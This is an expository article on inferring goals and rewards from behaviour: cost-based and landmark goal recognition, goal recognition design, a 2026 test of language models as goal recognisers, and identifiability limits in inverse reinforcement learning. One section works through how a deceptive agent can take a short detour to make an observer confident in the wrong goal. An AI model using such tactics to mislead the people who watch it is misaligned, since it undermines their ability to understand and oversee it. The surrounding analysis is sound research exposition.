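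P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G, O)))

Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the prior. The rationality parameter β represents how strongly the agent prefers efficient plans. At β = 0, the agent ignores efficiency, so its behaviour carries no information about its goal. As β grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the most efficient plan. At intermediate values, the agent is approximately rational and makes large mistakes less often than small ones.

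Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), found a simpler difference that nearly always gives the same result for inferring an agent's destination. For each possible goal, they take the cost of the lowest-cost plan that matches the observations and subtract the cost of the lowest-cost plan overall. The result is the extra cost of matching the observations. A further simplification makes the likelihood proportional to exp(−β × extra cost).

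Suppose an agent starts at (0,0) on a grid, where each horizontal or vertical step costs 1. It may be heading for (4,3) or (4,−3), both seven steps away. It takes four steps right and then moves up. With equal priors and β = 1, the probabilities of the two goals change as follows.

| Steps seen | Total cost to (4,3) | Total cost to (4,−3) | Extra cost for (4,−3) | Probability of (4,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
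| Four right | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Then one up | 7 | 9 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Then a second up | 7 | 11 | 4 | 0.98 |

After the first step up, reaching the lower goal takes 2 extra steps, because the agent would have to come back down. The probability of the upper goal is therefore 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Ramírez and Geffner's original formula gives 0.81.

These numbers depend heavily on β. With β = 0.5, the first step up gives 0.73, and with β = 2 it gives 0.98. They also depend on the prior. An observer who initially thought the lower goal nine times as probable would still slightly favour it after one step up, but would favour the other goal after the second.

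The observer must also know the agent's costs. If the agent dislikes a corridor that the observer considers as good as any other, the observer will mistake a detour around it for evidence about the destination. A lower β makes the observer less sure of such conclusions, but it does so for every detour, not only the misleading ones.

### What the cost comparison ignores

If we add a third candidate at (7,0), straight ahead of the agent and also seven steps away, four steps right are on a shortest route to all three goals. They still favour (7,0), because its only shortest route begins with four steps right, while only one of the 35 shortest routes to (4,3) does. If the agent picks at random among its shortest routes, the goal straight ahead has a probability of 0.95. By the same reasoning, three red cups in a row were evidence against "move a cup".

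Ramírez and Geffner's formula captures part of this. Avoiding the observed steps on the way to (7,0) would take 2 extra steps, so the observed steps are more likely under that goal, and the formula gives it a probability of 0.47. Masters and Sardina's simpler formula gives each goal a probability of one third.

Both formulas are limited because they consider only the optimal plan of each kind and not the number of plans, an approximation that Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge. Masters and Sardina show that the original formula easily loses its advantage. In one of their examples, it gives a goal with two shortest routes exactly the same probability as a goal with 3,003. They also note that the formulas rarely differ, and never did in the 990 problems they generated from video-game maps and room layouts.

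In the simpler formula, the steps taken so far count the same for every goal, so they cancel out when the observer compares goals. The upper goal has a probability of 0.88 whether the agent walked directly to (4,1) or wandered for 30 steps before reaching it. Masters and Sardina proved that the ranking of goals depends only on where the agent started and where it is now. An airport could therefore calculate in advance where a particular gate becomes the most probable destination. But a guard who saw a passenger set out for one gate, stop and turn back would probably learn something that the formula leaves out.

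### Counting landmarks

Comparing plan costs is slow because the planner has to solve two problems for every candidate goal. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues prove in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) that computing the best-fitting goals exactly is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on all cases. In one test by Ramírez and Geffner, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. A planner that guaranteed an optimal plan took 20 to 35 minutes per problem. A faster planner took less than a minute, but the true word was among the top-ranked words only 73% of the time, even when every action was visible.

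Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, avoid most of this work by using landmarks. A landmark is a fact or action that every plan for a goal must include. A program finds the landmarks of each candidate once and then only has to count:

score(G, O) = landmarks of G observed so far / all landmarks of G

Their example also uses lettered blocks. The candidate goals are the words RED, BED and SAD, read from the top of the tower down. Suppose D starts on B, E starts on A, and the other blocks are on the table. The agent takes D off B, puts it on the table, takes E off A, puts E on D and picks up R. The table gives each word's score, with only actions counted as landmarks, and its number of extra actions.

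| Goal | After three actions | After four | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | 3/6, no extra cost | 4/6, no extra cost | 5/6, no extra cost |
| BED | 3/6, no extra cost | 4/6, no extra cost | 4/6, 2 extra |
| SAD | 3/7, no extra cost | 3/7, 2 extra | 3/7, 4 extra |

After five actions, both methods select RED. After three, their results differ because the landmark score already ranks SAD below the other words. The actions are not evidence against SAD, since it requires all three just as the other words do. It scores lower only because it has one more landmark. Pereira and colleagues also developed a version that gives more weight to landmarks that few candidates share, such as picking up R, which is a landmark only for RED.

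### How long a goal can stay hidden

In the grid with two goals, an agent on a shortest route can take at most four steps that fit both goals. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, call this number worst-case distinctiveness. It is the length of the longest action sequence that begins an optimal plan for at least two goals. Once an agent following an optimal plan has taken more steps than this, its actions fit at most one goal.

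Most agents reveal their goals sooner. If an agent heading for (4,3) picks at random among its 35 shortest routes, it takes one ambiguous step on average.

Keren and colleagues compute the measure for a pair of goals by having a planner control two imaginary agents, one for each goal, that start together. The agents get a small discount on each action they perform together, so the planner keeps them together for as long as possible, but the discount is too small to make a detour worthwhile. The number of steps before they separate is the worst-case distinctiveness of that pair.

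A designer can lower the worst-case number of steps by changing the layout. A wall between (0,0) and (1,0) forces the agent to step up or down first, so the worst case falls from four steps to zero, and both goals are still seven steps away. Keren and colleagues do the same in a model airport with one entrance and two gates, where a single barrier also lowers the number from four to zero. Their method looks for the fewest actions to block without lengthening the shortest route to any goal.

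With the wall in place, an agent heading for the upper goal could still step down first, at an extra cost of 2, and mislead the observer. The original guarantee does not cover such an agent. A follow-up paper, *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015), extends the measure to agents that do not follow an optimal plan, whether on purpose or out of naivety.

### Shared steps, gaps and nested goals

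Ambiguity from shared early steps disappears if the observer waits. The agent in the grid has to turn no later than (4,0), and the turn reveals which goal it is pursuing.

Gaps in the record pose a different problem, because the action that reveals the goal may go unobserved. Suppose a camera covers the whole grid except the last column, which contains both goals. An agent that walks along the middle row and then turns into that column can complete all seven steps without revealing its goal. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* redefines worst-case distinctiveness as the largest number of steps an agent can take before the observed part of its path reveals its goal. It proposes reducing this number by choosing where to place sensors. A sensor on the last column would bring it back to four.

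Some records contain actions that don't belong to the plan, for example because a sensor misfired. Meneguzzi and colleagues give an example with two goals, each three steps from the start. The agent takes a roundabout seven-step path to one of them, and the sensor records an eighth step that never happened. A plan that includes all eight recorded steps takes 13 steps to reach the true goal and 11 to reach the other, so the method picks the wrong goal. If the method may ignore up to 20% of the observations, it drops the false step. The plans then take 7 and 9 steps, and the method picks the true goal.

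One goal can also contain another. In the intrusion-detection problems of Ramírez and Geffner, a hacker may want to gain access to a server, vandalise it, steal information, or do some combination of these on up to three servers. A hacker who has gained access to one server has achieved the smallest goal, but may be partway through a larger one. Keren and colleagues show that the ambiguous part of a plan can be as long as the whole route to the nearer of two goals. On the grid, this happens if the candidate goals are (4,0) and (7,0), because every step to the nearer goal is also a step towards the farther one. A recording that ends at (4,0) does not show whether the agent would have continued.

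Waiting might settle that case, but it doesn't help with the cups. "The red cup is on the shelf" contains "a cup is on the shelf", since the first cannot be true without the second. If the red cup is the nearest cup, the cheapest plan for either goal is to fetch it, so even a complete recording fits both at no extra cost. A different scene could separate them, such as one where the blue cup is nearer. (For some reward functions even that fails, because they produce the same behaviour in every scene.)

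### Agents that know someone is watching

These calculations assume that the agent acts as it would if unobserved. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) calls this keyhole recognition, in which the agent is unaware of the observer or does not care. An agent that knows about the observer may instead cooperate, which is intended recognition, or resist, which is obstructed recognition.

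On the grid, all three kinds of agent can behave differently with few or no extra steps. A cooperative agent heading for (4,3) steps up straight away. Its route is still seven steps long, but the observer assigns the correct goal a probability of 0.88 after one step instead of five. Researchers, including Persiani and Hellström in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, call such planning legible. An agent that wants privacy walks right for four steps, which doesn't lengthen its route either. A deceptive agent heading for (4,−3) can take a step up from (4,0) before turning round, which adds two steps to its route and makes the observer 88% confident in the wrong goal. Competing agents have a reason to deceive because, as Huber and colleagues point out, they may lose an advantage by revealing what they want.

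An observer that knows which kind of agent it is watching should interpret the same steps differently. A step up is weak evidence if the agent is resisting. Even four steps right are informative if the agent is cooperative, because it would have turned by then to signal either of the two goals, so it may want something straight ahead.

People who record demonstrations for a robot usually know they are being recorded and want the robot to understand. A method designed for unaware agents may therefore miss some of the information in their demonstrations. This is only true if the person knows which other goals the robot might be considering. Someone who has never thought of "move a red thing" as a possible goal has no reason to choose actions that rule it out.

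### When the true goal is not on the list

Meneguzzi and colleagues explicitly assume in their formal definition that the true goal is one of the candidates. If it isn't, the probabilities still add up to 1 over the candidates, so a wrong goal can receive a high probability.

Suppose the agent on the grid ignores both candidates and walks ten steps left, towards something that the observer has never considered. Reaching either candidate would now take 20 extra steps in total. Since this increase is the same for both, each still has a probability of 0.5, as before the agent moved. If the agent then takes one step up, the probability of the upper goal rises to 0.88, the same as when the agent was on a shortest route there, even though it is now ten columns to the left of where it started.

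The extra cost itself is the sign that something is wrong. With β = 1, an extra cost of 20 multiplies the likelihood by about two in a billion, but dividing by the total hides how small the likelihood was. An observer should therefore check how well the best candidate fits before trusting its probability. The strict method of 2009 does this automatically, because it rejects every candidate when none fits. But it also rejects every candidate when a listed goal is right and the agent has merely wasted a step.

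Adding "none of these" to the list is hard because applying Bayes' rule then requires the probability of each path under an unspecified goal. The observer may also lack information about something other than the goal. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of the wider field, Albrecht and Stone (2018) warn that predictions can be very unreliable if the observer does not know which factors the agent bases its decisions on and cannot reconstruct them from its history.

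### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model given a record of actions in its prompt has to solve the same problem as these planning programs. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) compared four models with the landmark method. The prompt described the domain and the initial state in a standard planning language and listed the candidate goals and the observed actions, with no solved examples. Each model had to score the candidate goals so that the scores added up to 1, name the highest-scoring goal or goals, and then explain its reasoning.

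The problems came from four domains. Blocks World involves stacking blocks, Driverlog involves drivers, trucks and packages, and Dock-Worker Robots has very long plans with many objects. Campus is simple, with short plans and only two candidate goals. Across all domains, problems had about 14 candidates on average. The models saw 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of each plan's actions. There were 429 problems at each partial level and 163 at 100%.

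Accuracy is the share of problems in which the true goal was among those the model returned. A model could score 100% accuracy by returning every candidate, so the researchers also measured precision, which divides each success by the number of goals returned. The last two columns of the table give the value after 10% of the actions, then after 100%.

| Recogniser | Accuracy at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Precision | Goals returned |
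|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 59% | 69% | 87% | 99% | 39%, 89% | 1.3, 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 77% | 86% | 97% | 28%, 94% | 4.9, 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 45% | 55% | 79% | 15%, 66% | 4.6, 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 36% | 38% | 45% | 16%, 32% | 4.1, 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 7% | 21% | 25% | 3%, 24% | 0.1, 0.3 |

With the complete record, the landmark method found the true goal almost every time, while GPT-4o was right only 45% of the time, so GPT-4o failed to use the evidence available. It did worst in Dock-Worker Robots, where a complete record had 52 actions on average. It returned an average of 1.9 of about 7 candidate goals and was right 25% of the time, about as often as if it had picked that many goals at random. The landmark method and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, were both right 93% of the time on the same problems.

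The results at 10% are harder to interpret, because a wrong answer may come from ambiguity in the record or a mistake by the observer. In Blocks World, 10% of a plan was about two actions. In Ramírez and Geffner's earlier block-stacking problems, which also had about 20 candidate goals, the exact cost comparison returned six goals on average at this level, always including the true one. The landmark method in the 2026 test returned only 1.3 goals on average in Blocks World and was right 44% of the time. If the two sets of problems are similar, it was choosing among goals that could not be distinguished from the actions seen so far. An observer that returns six goals in this situation is less precise but better reflects the evidence.

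This also explains why GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 47% to 37% when it saw more actions. It returned an average of 4.6 goals after seeing 10% of the actions and 2.0 after seeing 30%, so it had fewer chances to include the true one. Its precision rose from 15% to 22%.

The models' explanations help locate some of the failures. In one Blocks World problem, GPT-4o correctly worked out that block A ended up on block W, but then gave the maximum score to a goal with block O on W. In another, it wrote that no candidate goal mentioned the block the agent had moved, although several did. Gusmão and colleagues also report that GPT-4o tended to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-5.4 reasoned better about actions missing from the record, but often settled on one goal too early.

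Some errors may have occurred because the models were not told in the prompt that actions might be missing. A record with gaps can appear to break the rules of the domain, for example when an agent puts down a block that it never picked up. Qwen sometimes responded that the sequence was impossible and refused to continue. It also often returned nothing, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well it can infer goals.

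Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, did much better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. This is probably because it reasoned more. GPT-OSS-20B produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200. The list of scores and the explanation would take up much of those 1,200 tokens, and the prompt asked for the explanation last, so GPT-5.4 probably chose its scores with little prior reasoning. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order so that a written argument could not influence the scores. They leave open whether models such as GPT-4o would do better if they reasoned first.

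Stronger models have appeared since these experiments, but nobody seems to have published results for them on the same test. Given how well GPT-OSS-20B did, a newer model that reasons before it answers would probably come close to the landmark method on complete records. In Blocks World, better reasoning would still not narrow a record of two actions to a single goal, because several goals fit those actions.

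## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Goal recognition chooses from a list of candidate goals written in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning uses no list, so every possible reward function is a candidate. An observer can therefore find goals that nobody thought to list, and can estimate how much of one thing a person would give up for another. But infinitely many reward functions explain any behaviour equally well, even if the observer has unlimited recordings of it. Researchers have worked out which reward functions these are, what further evidence distinguishes them, and when the difference matters.

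### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward of 1 received t steps from now counts as γ^t. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding which rewards would lead to a known policy in a known environment.

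Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its modern form in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain rewards for training agents to do a particular task well. They also observed that a reward function often describes behaviour more briefly than a policy does. For example, a reward for putting red cups on the shelf applies in any kitchen, while a policy has to specify an action for every arrangement of the objects.

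For rewards that depend only on the state, Ng and Russell proved that a policy π is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a contains the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and P_π contains those under the policy. The condition means that the agent can never gain by switching to action a for one step. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition always holds, so every policy is optimal. The three trips to the shelf are therefore consistent with a person who doesn't care about cups.

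A reward function is identifiable from some kind of evidence if an unlimited amount of that evidence would single it out. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why this fails. The first is representational unidentifiability, where different reward functions express the same preferences. For example, doubling every reward or adding the same number to each leaves the preferences unchanged. Amin and Singh consider this harmless, and they include the zero reward in this category because no experiment can exclude it. The second is experimental unidentifiability, where the same actions are optimal under two reward functions in the observed environment but different actions are optimal in another. This can make a robot do the wrong thing when the environment changes.

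### Potential shaping

A change called potential shaping can make rewards look very different without affecting which policies are optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. The potential Φ assigns any number to each state, except that it is zero where the task ends. The agent receives γΦ(s′) for entering a state and pays Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. Because of the discount, the payment is worth exactly as much as the earlier bonus, so they cancel. Over a whole route, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every route.

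Suppose a person is holding a dirty cup (state s). Putting it straight on the shelf ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Taking it to the sink first (state m) gives a reward of 0, and shelving the clean cup then gives 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route through the sink is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, more than the 0.5 for shelving it dirty, so the person washes the cup.

If we now add a potential of 2 at the sink and 0 elsewhere, the step to the sink earns 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the step from the sink to the shelf earns 1 − 2 = −1. The total is 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9, as before.

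| Reward function | Step to the sink | Step from sink to shelf | Value of washing, γ = 0.9 | Value of washing, γ = 0.4 | Value of shelving at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Altered | 1.8 | −1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The original rewards describe a person who wants a clean cup on the shelf, and the altered ones describe a person who loves being at the sink and hates leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, both people wash the cup. At 0.4, the first would shelve the cup dirty, but the second would still go to the sink because the bonus for being there and the later penalty for leaving no longer cancel.

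Adding a constant to the reward of every step can change which behaviour is best. In the same example, subtracting 1 from each reward makes washing first worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 and shelving at once worth −0.5, so the person stops washing cups. Washing first loses more because it takes more steps. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, treats constant shifts as harmless only if episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

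### How much one policy leaves open

If a perfectly rational person washes the cup, we learn only that washing is worth more than 0.5, or more than whatever shelving a dirty cup is worth. We learn more from a person who sometimes picks the worse option, because how often they choose each option depends on how much better one is than the other. Under the Boltzmann assumption used in goal recognition, with β = 1, a person washes the cup 60% of the time if that route is better by 0.4.

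Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived every reward function consistent with such a policy. Their agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, whose weight λ the observer knows. The possible rewards are

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T gives the probability of each next state. The function v can be anything, and each choice of v gives exactly one reward function. It represents the value of being in a state, including all the rewards still to come, and behaviour alone doesn't determine it.

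Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The policy provides only three independent numbers per state, because the four action probabilities add up to 1, so it provides 30 numbers in total and leaves 10 rewards free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this freedom remains however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to continuous states and actions, such as the position of a robot arm.

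If v is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. In the sink example with λ = 1, the step to the sink earns −0.51, shelving the dirty cup earns −0.91, and shelving the clean cup earns 0. Someone with these rewards would ignore the future and slightly prefer walking to the sink over shelving the dirty cup. Yet these rewards reproduce the observed behaviour as well as the original ones do.

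### Changing the environment or the discount factor

Rewards that explain the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another, so an observer can learn more by watching the same person in several environments. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. Square y lies on one of these paths and might also be rewarding. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding, and another layout shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

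Amin and Singh can find the rewards of d states to within ε in about log(d/ε) experiments if the observer can create any environment on that fixed set of states. They scale the rewards so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has 1. To find the best state, they pair up the states, let the agent choose between the two in each pair, and repeat with the winners until one remains. They find the worst state in the same way. Then they offer the agent a choice between staying in a given state and a gamble between the best and the worst. The state's reward is the probability of the best state at which the agent is indifferent. One experiment can test many states at once, so with 100 states and a precision of 0.01, each of the three searches would take about seven experiments.

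This guarantee requires an agent that acts optimally in every environment and an observer with unrealistic control over what each action does. An observer who can choose only from a limited set of environments can still pick each one to rule out as many remaining rewards as possible. Amin and Singh prove that this greedy approach needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best strategy. In tests on 10-by-10 mazes where the best square had a reward of 10, the best method using a single maze still misjudged some square's reward by more than 5.

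Cao and colleagues showed that two environments can be enough if the agent is noisy in the way they assume. The two demonstrators must have the same reward function but different discount factors or different transition probabilities. The reward is then identifiable up to a constant, provided that the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing". This means that if two functions w and w̃ satisfy

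w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. Otherwise, a change in the rewards could pass for a change in future value in both environments at once.

In the sink example, a second discount factor distinguishes the original rewards from the altered ones. With a discount factor γ of 0.4, a noisy person washes the cup 48% of the time under the original rewards, but would wash it 71% of the time under the altered ones. The log odds of washing equal the reward for going to the sink, minus the reward for shelving at once, plus γ times the reward for shelving the clean cup. Under the original rewards, they are 0.4 at γ = 0.9 and −0.1 at γ = 0.4. Lowering γ by 0.5 lowers the log odds by 0.5, so the reward for shelving the clean cup must be 1. An observer still can't detect a constant added to the rewards for both of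 the person's initial options.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. They built a matrix from the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, the number of independent equations it contains, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. They generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions each, and every pair passed with the required rank of 35.

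When only the discount factor differs, the test reduces to comparing the effects of the actions, and the required rank is |S| − 1. The sink example has three states, so it needs a rank of 2, but its rank is only 1 because the person has a real choice in just one state. This shortfall left a constant undetected, so two discount factors are not always enough.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that some rewards can't be identified, however many demonstrators are observed. This happens whenever the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the weather or a stock price. For example, a person might enjoy every sunny day, but nothing they do changes the weather, so this enjoyment never affects their choices. Recordings of their behaviour therefore can't reveal it, and a robot that helps them in the kitchen doesn't need to know about it.

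It may be enough for the recovered reward to lead to the right behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that two demonstrators are sufficient for this exactly when a third, acting in the new environment, would not narrow down the possible rewards any further. In a 400-state grid where wind pushed the agent, the reward was never identifiable. But after four demonstrators with different winds, more demonstrators added no information about the reward, and the recovered reward gave optimal behaviour under other wind patterns.

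*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited feedback, if the available behaviours don't differ in every respect that matters. For example, if all the cups in a room are red and nothing else is, no amount of feedback in that room can show whether colour or shape matters. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which a learner varies its own strategy and watches how another player responds. Each strategy acts as a new environment for that player. The paper aims only to find a reward that produces approximately the same best responses, since the exact reward may be impossible to recover.

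### What each kind of evidence leaves open

People can also teach a reward by comparing recordings, for example by choosing the better of two attempts to put away a cup. Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited evidence of several kinds would leave undetermined about the reward in a fixed environment. The comparisons in the table are noisy, meaning the person errs more often when two recordings are almost equally good.

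| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| How often a noisily rational agent takes each action | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible outcomes of an action |
| Comparisons of complete recordings | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
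| Comparisons of fragments of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones because a person's error rate shows how much better one recording is than another, not just which is better. Learning this from the error rate requires knowing the exact form of the noise and seeing each comparison many times, which real data rarely allow.

An ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the evidence gives the same result in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues show that nearly all the sources of evidence they study are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. The exception is perfect comparisons in an environment that involves chance. For example, knowing that a clean cup is better than a dirty one, and a dirty one better than a broken one, doesn't settle whether to risk breaking a cup by washing it.

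The ambiguities become dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose a person places a cup on a wobbly shelf, where it stays half the time and otherwise falls and breaks. If the person gets a reward of 1 when it stays and 0 when it breaks, placing it there is worth 0.5 on average. It is also worth 0.5 if the rewards are −100 when it stays and 101 when it breaks, so nobody can tell from the person's actions on the wobbly shelf which rewards apply. On a firm shelf, where the cup always stays, placing it is worth 1 under the first rewards and −100 under the second.

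Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an action has different effects in the new environment, then for any value we choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that value. The proof requires rewards that can depend on an action's outcome. Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues reach more hopeful conclusions because they let rewards depend only on states and actions, and they observe several environments.

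### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

All these results assume that the observer knows how the person's rewards lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this assumption is always partly false, because a complete account of how people act on their preferences would answer many of the main questions of psychology. Earlier experiments they review found that a wrong, or misspecified, model of the demonstrator can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that better models reduce these errors.

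Suppose a perfectly rational person with a discount factor of 0.4 shelves the dirty cup, which is the best choice under the original rewards. An observer who knows that a dirty cup is worth 0.5 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that a clean cup is worth at most 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, when its true value is 1. More recordings of the same choice would only make the observer more confident in this wrong range.

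A missing fact about the situation can also mislead the observer. If a person avoids the blue cup because it is too hot to touch, an observer with no record of temperature may infer that the person dislikes blue. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can reflect a person's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences.

Using a more realistic model of the demonstrator doesn't always make the reward identifiable. Most methods assume that each further step of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same factor, γ. But many people prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, and $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, a pattern psychologists describe with hyperbolic discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of such demonstrators generally doesn't contain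 enough information to identify the correct optimal policy, let alone the exact reward.

### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer who tries to infer a person's reward together with their way of making decisions can't determine both from behaviour, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

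The argument starts from the premise that a person's behaviour comes from a reward R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's policy, then p(R) = π. The observer knows π and has to work out p and R.

Without restrictions on the planner, every reward function fits. For any R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Another planner can do the opposite of p by treating every reward as a penalty, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that (−p)(−R) = p(R), and a person with the opposite wants and the opposite way of pursuing them behaves identically. For the red cup, the possible pairs include these:

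| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the actions that earn the most | 1 for a red cup on the shelf |
| Picks the actions that earn the least | −1 for a red cup on the shelf |
| Carries out the observed policy regardless of reward | 0 for everything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever action the person in fact takes |

Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help identify its reward, because each candidate pair of planner and reward gives the right behaviour in all of them. Amin and Singh could recover the reward from several environments because they assumed that the agent was optimal, which fixes the planner.

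Most people would reject the last three pairs in the table as far-fetched, but a preference for simple explanations does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last two pairs consist of little more than the policy, so they are close to this minimum. The opposite pair is about as simple as the intended one because it only adds two minus signs.

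Simplicity alone does not single out the intended pair of reward and planner. "Wants red cups on the shelf and plans well" is much shorter than a list of every movement the person might make, but a planner that ignores rewards can contain the same description and use it to generate the movements. This second explanation assigns the person a reward of zero, and its program is hardly any longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is probably more complex than its rivals, since it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. Behaviour alone doesn't show how much of each offer was a mistake. The claim that the intended pair is more complex is a conjecture. Even if it is wrong, a preference for simplicity wouldn't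 single out the intended pair, because the opposite pair would be just as simple.

The result also depends on the programming language, as the paper acknowledges. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair has the shortest program, but only if they already knew the intended pair. The language would then merely contain the assumption the observer lacked.

### Assumptions that can choose between the pairs

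Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly. Even weak assumptions can rule out many explanations. For example, an observer who assumes that people get what they want more often than chance would predict can rule out the explanation that a person wants the opposite of what their actions achieve.

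Goal recognition methods already make such an assumption by using a positive β. The observer cannot determine the sign of β from the agent's steps. On the grid with an upper and a lower goal, one step up gave the upper goal a probability of 0.88 at β = 1. With β = −1, which describes an agent that prefers costly plans, the same step would give that goal a probability of 0.12.

But an assumption strong enough to single out one reward can also single out the wrong one. Suppose a person forgets their keys five mornings in a row, and the observer's model gives each lapse a probability of 12%. If the model treats lapses as independent, five in a row have a probability of about 1 in 40,000, so the observer will probably conclude that the person wants to be locked out. People make the same mistakes repeatedly, so an observer who assumes that mistakes are independent can misread a repeated mistake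 as a preference.

Armstrong has since suggested that language models already have the necessary assumptions, because they learn from text in which people explain one another's behaviour. For example, a chess master who plays a poor move in a match for a large prize has probably made a mistake, but the same move against the master's young daughter may be deliberate. Stories, news reports and everyday conversation contain many such judgements, and a model that predicts this text well has to reproduce them.

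Using a language model doesn't refute the theorem, since writing is also behaviour. Someone who always misstates their wishes could write "I want the cup on the shelf". A language model helps only if people usually mean what they write. This is also a normative assumption, but a very plausible one, and it lets the observer use far more evidence than a recording of someone's arm movements.

This works best where nearly everyone agrees. Few writers would describe the person with the red cup as trying and failing to keep it off the shelf, so a language model will rarely make that mistake. Judgements about irrationality vary much more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies where American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and where the order of the questions changed the values people reported. In such cases, a model would have to choose whose assumptions to use.

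A model can also have the assumptions but apply them incorrectly, as GPT-4o's mistakes in Blocks World show. Knowledge of ordinary motives can supply a prior, but it can't replace missing evidence about a particular person.

### Models that never represent a reward

A sequence model can avoid some of these problems by imitating a demonstration without representing any reward. Every compatible pair of planner and reward gives the same prediction of what the person will do next, so the model doesn't need to know which pair produced the behaviour. But an accurate imitator also copies the person's mistakes, such as forgetting their keys. If a user wants the model to do better than the demonstrator, the model has to separate mistakes from intentions, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies again.

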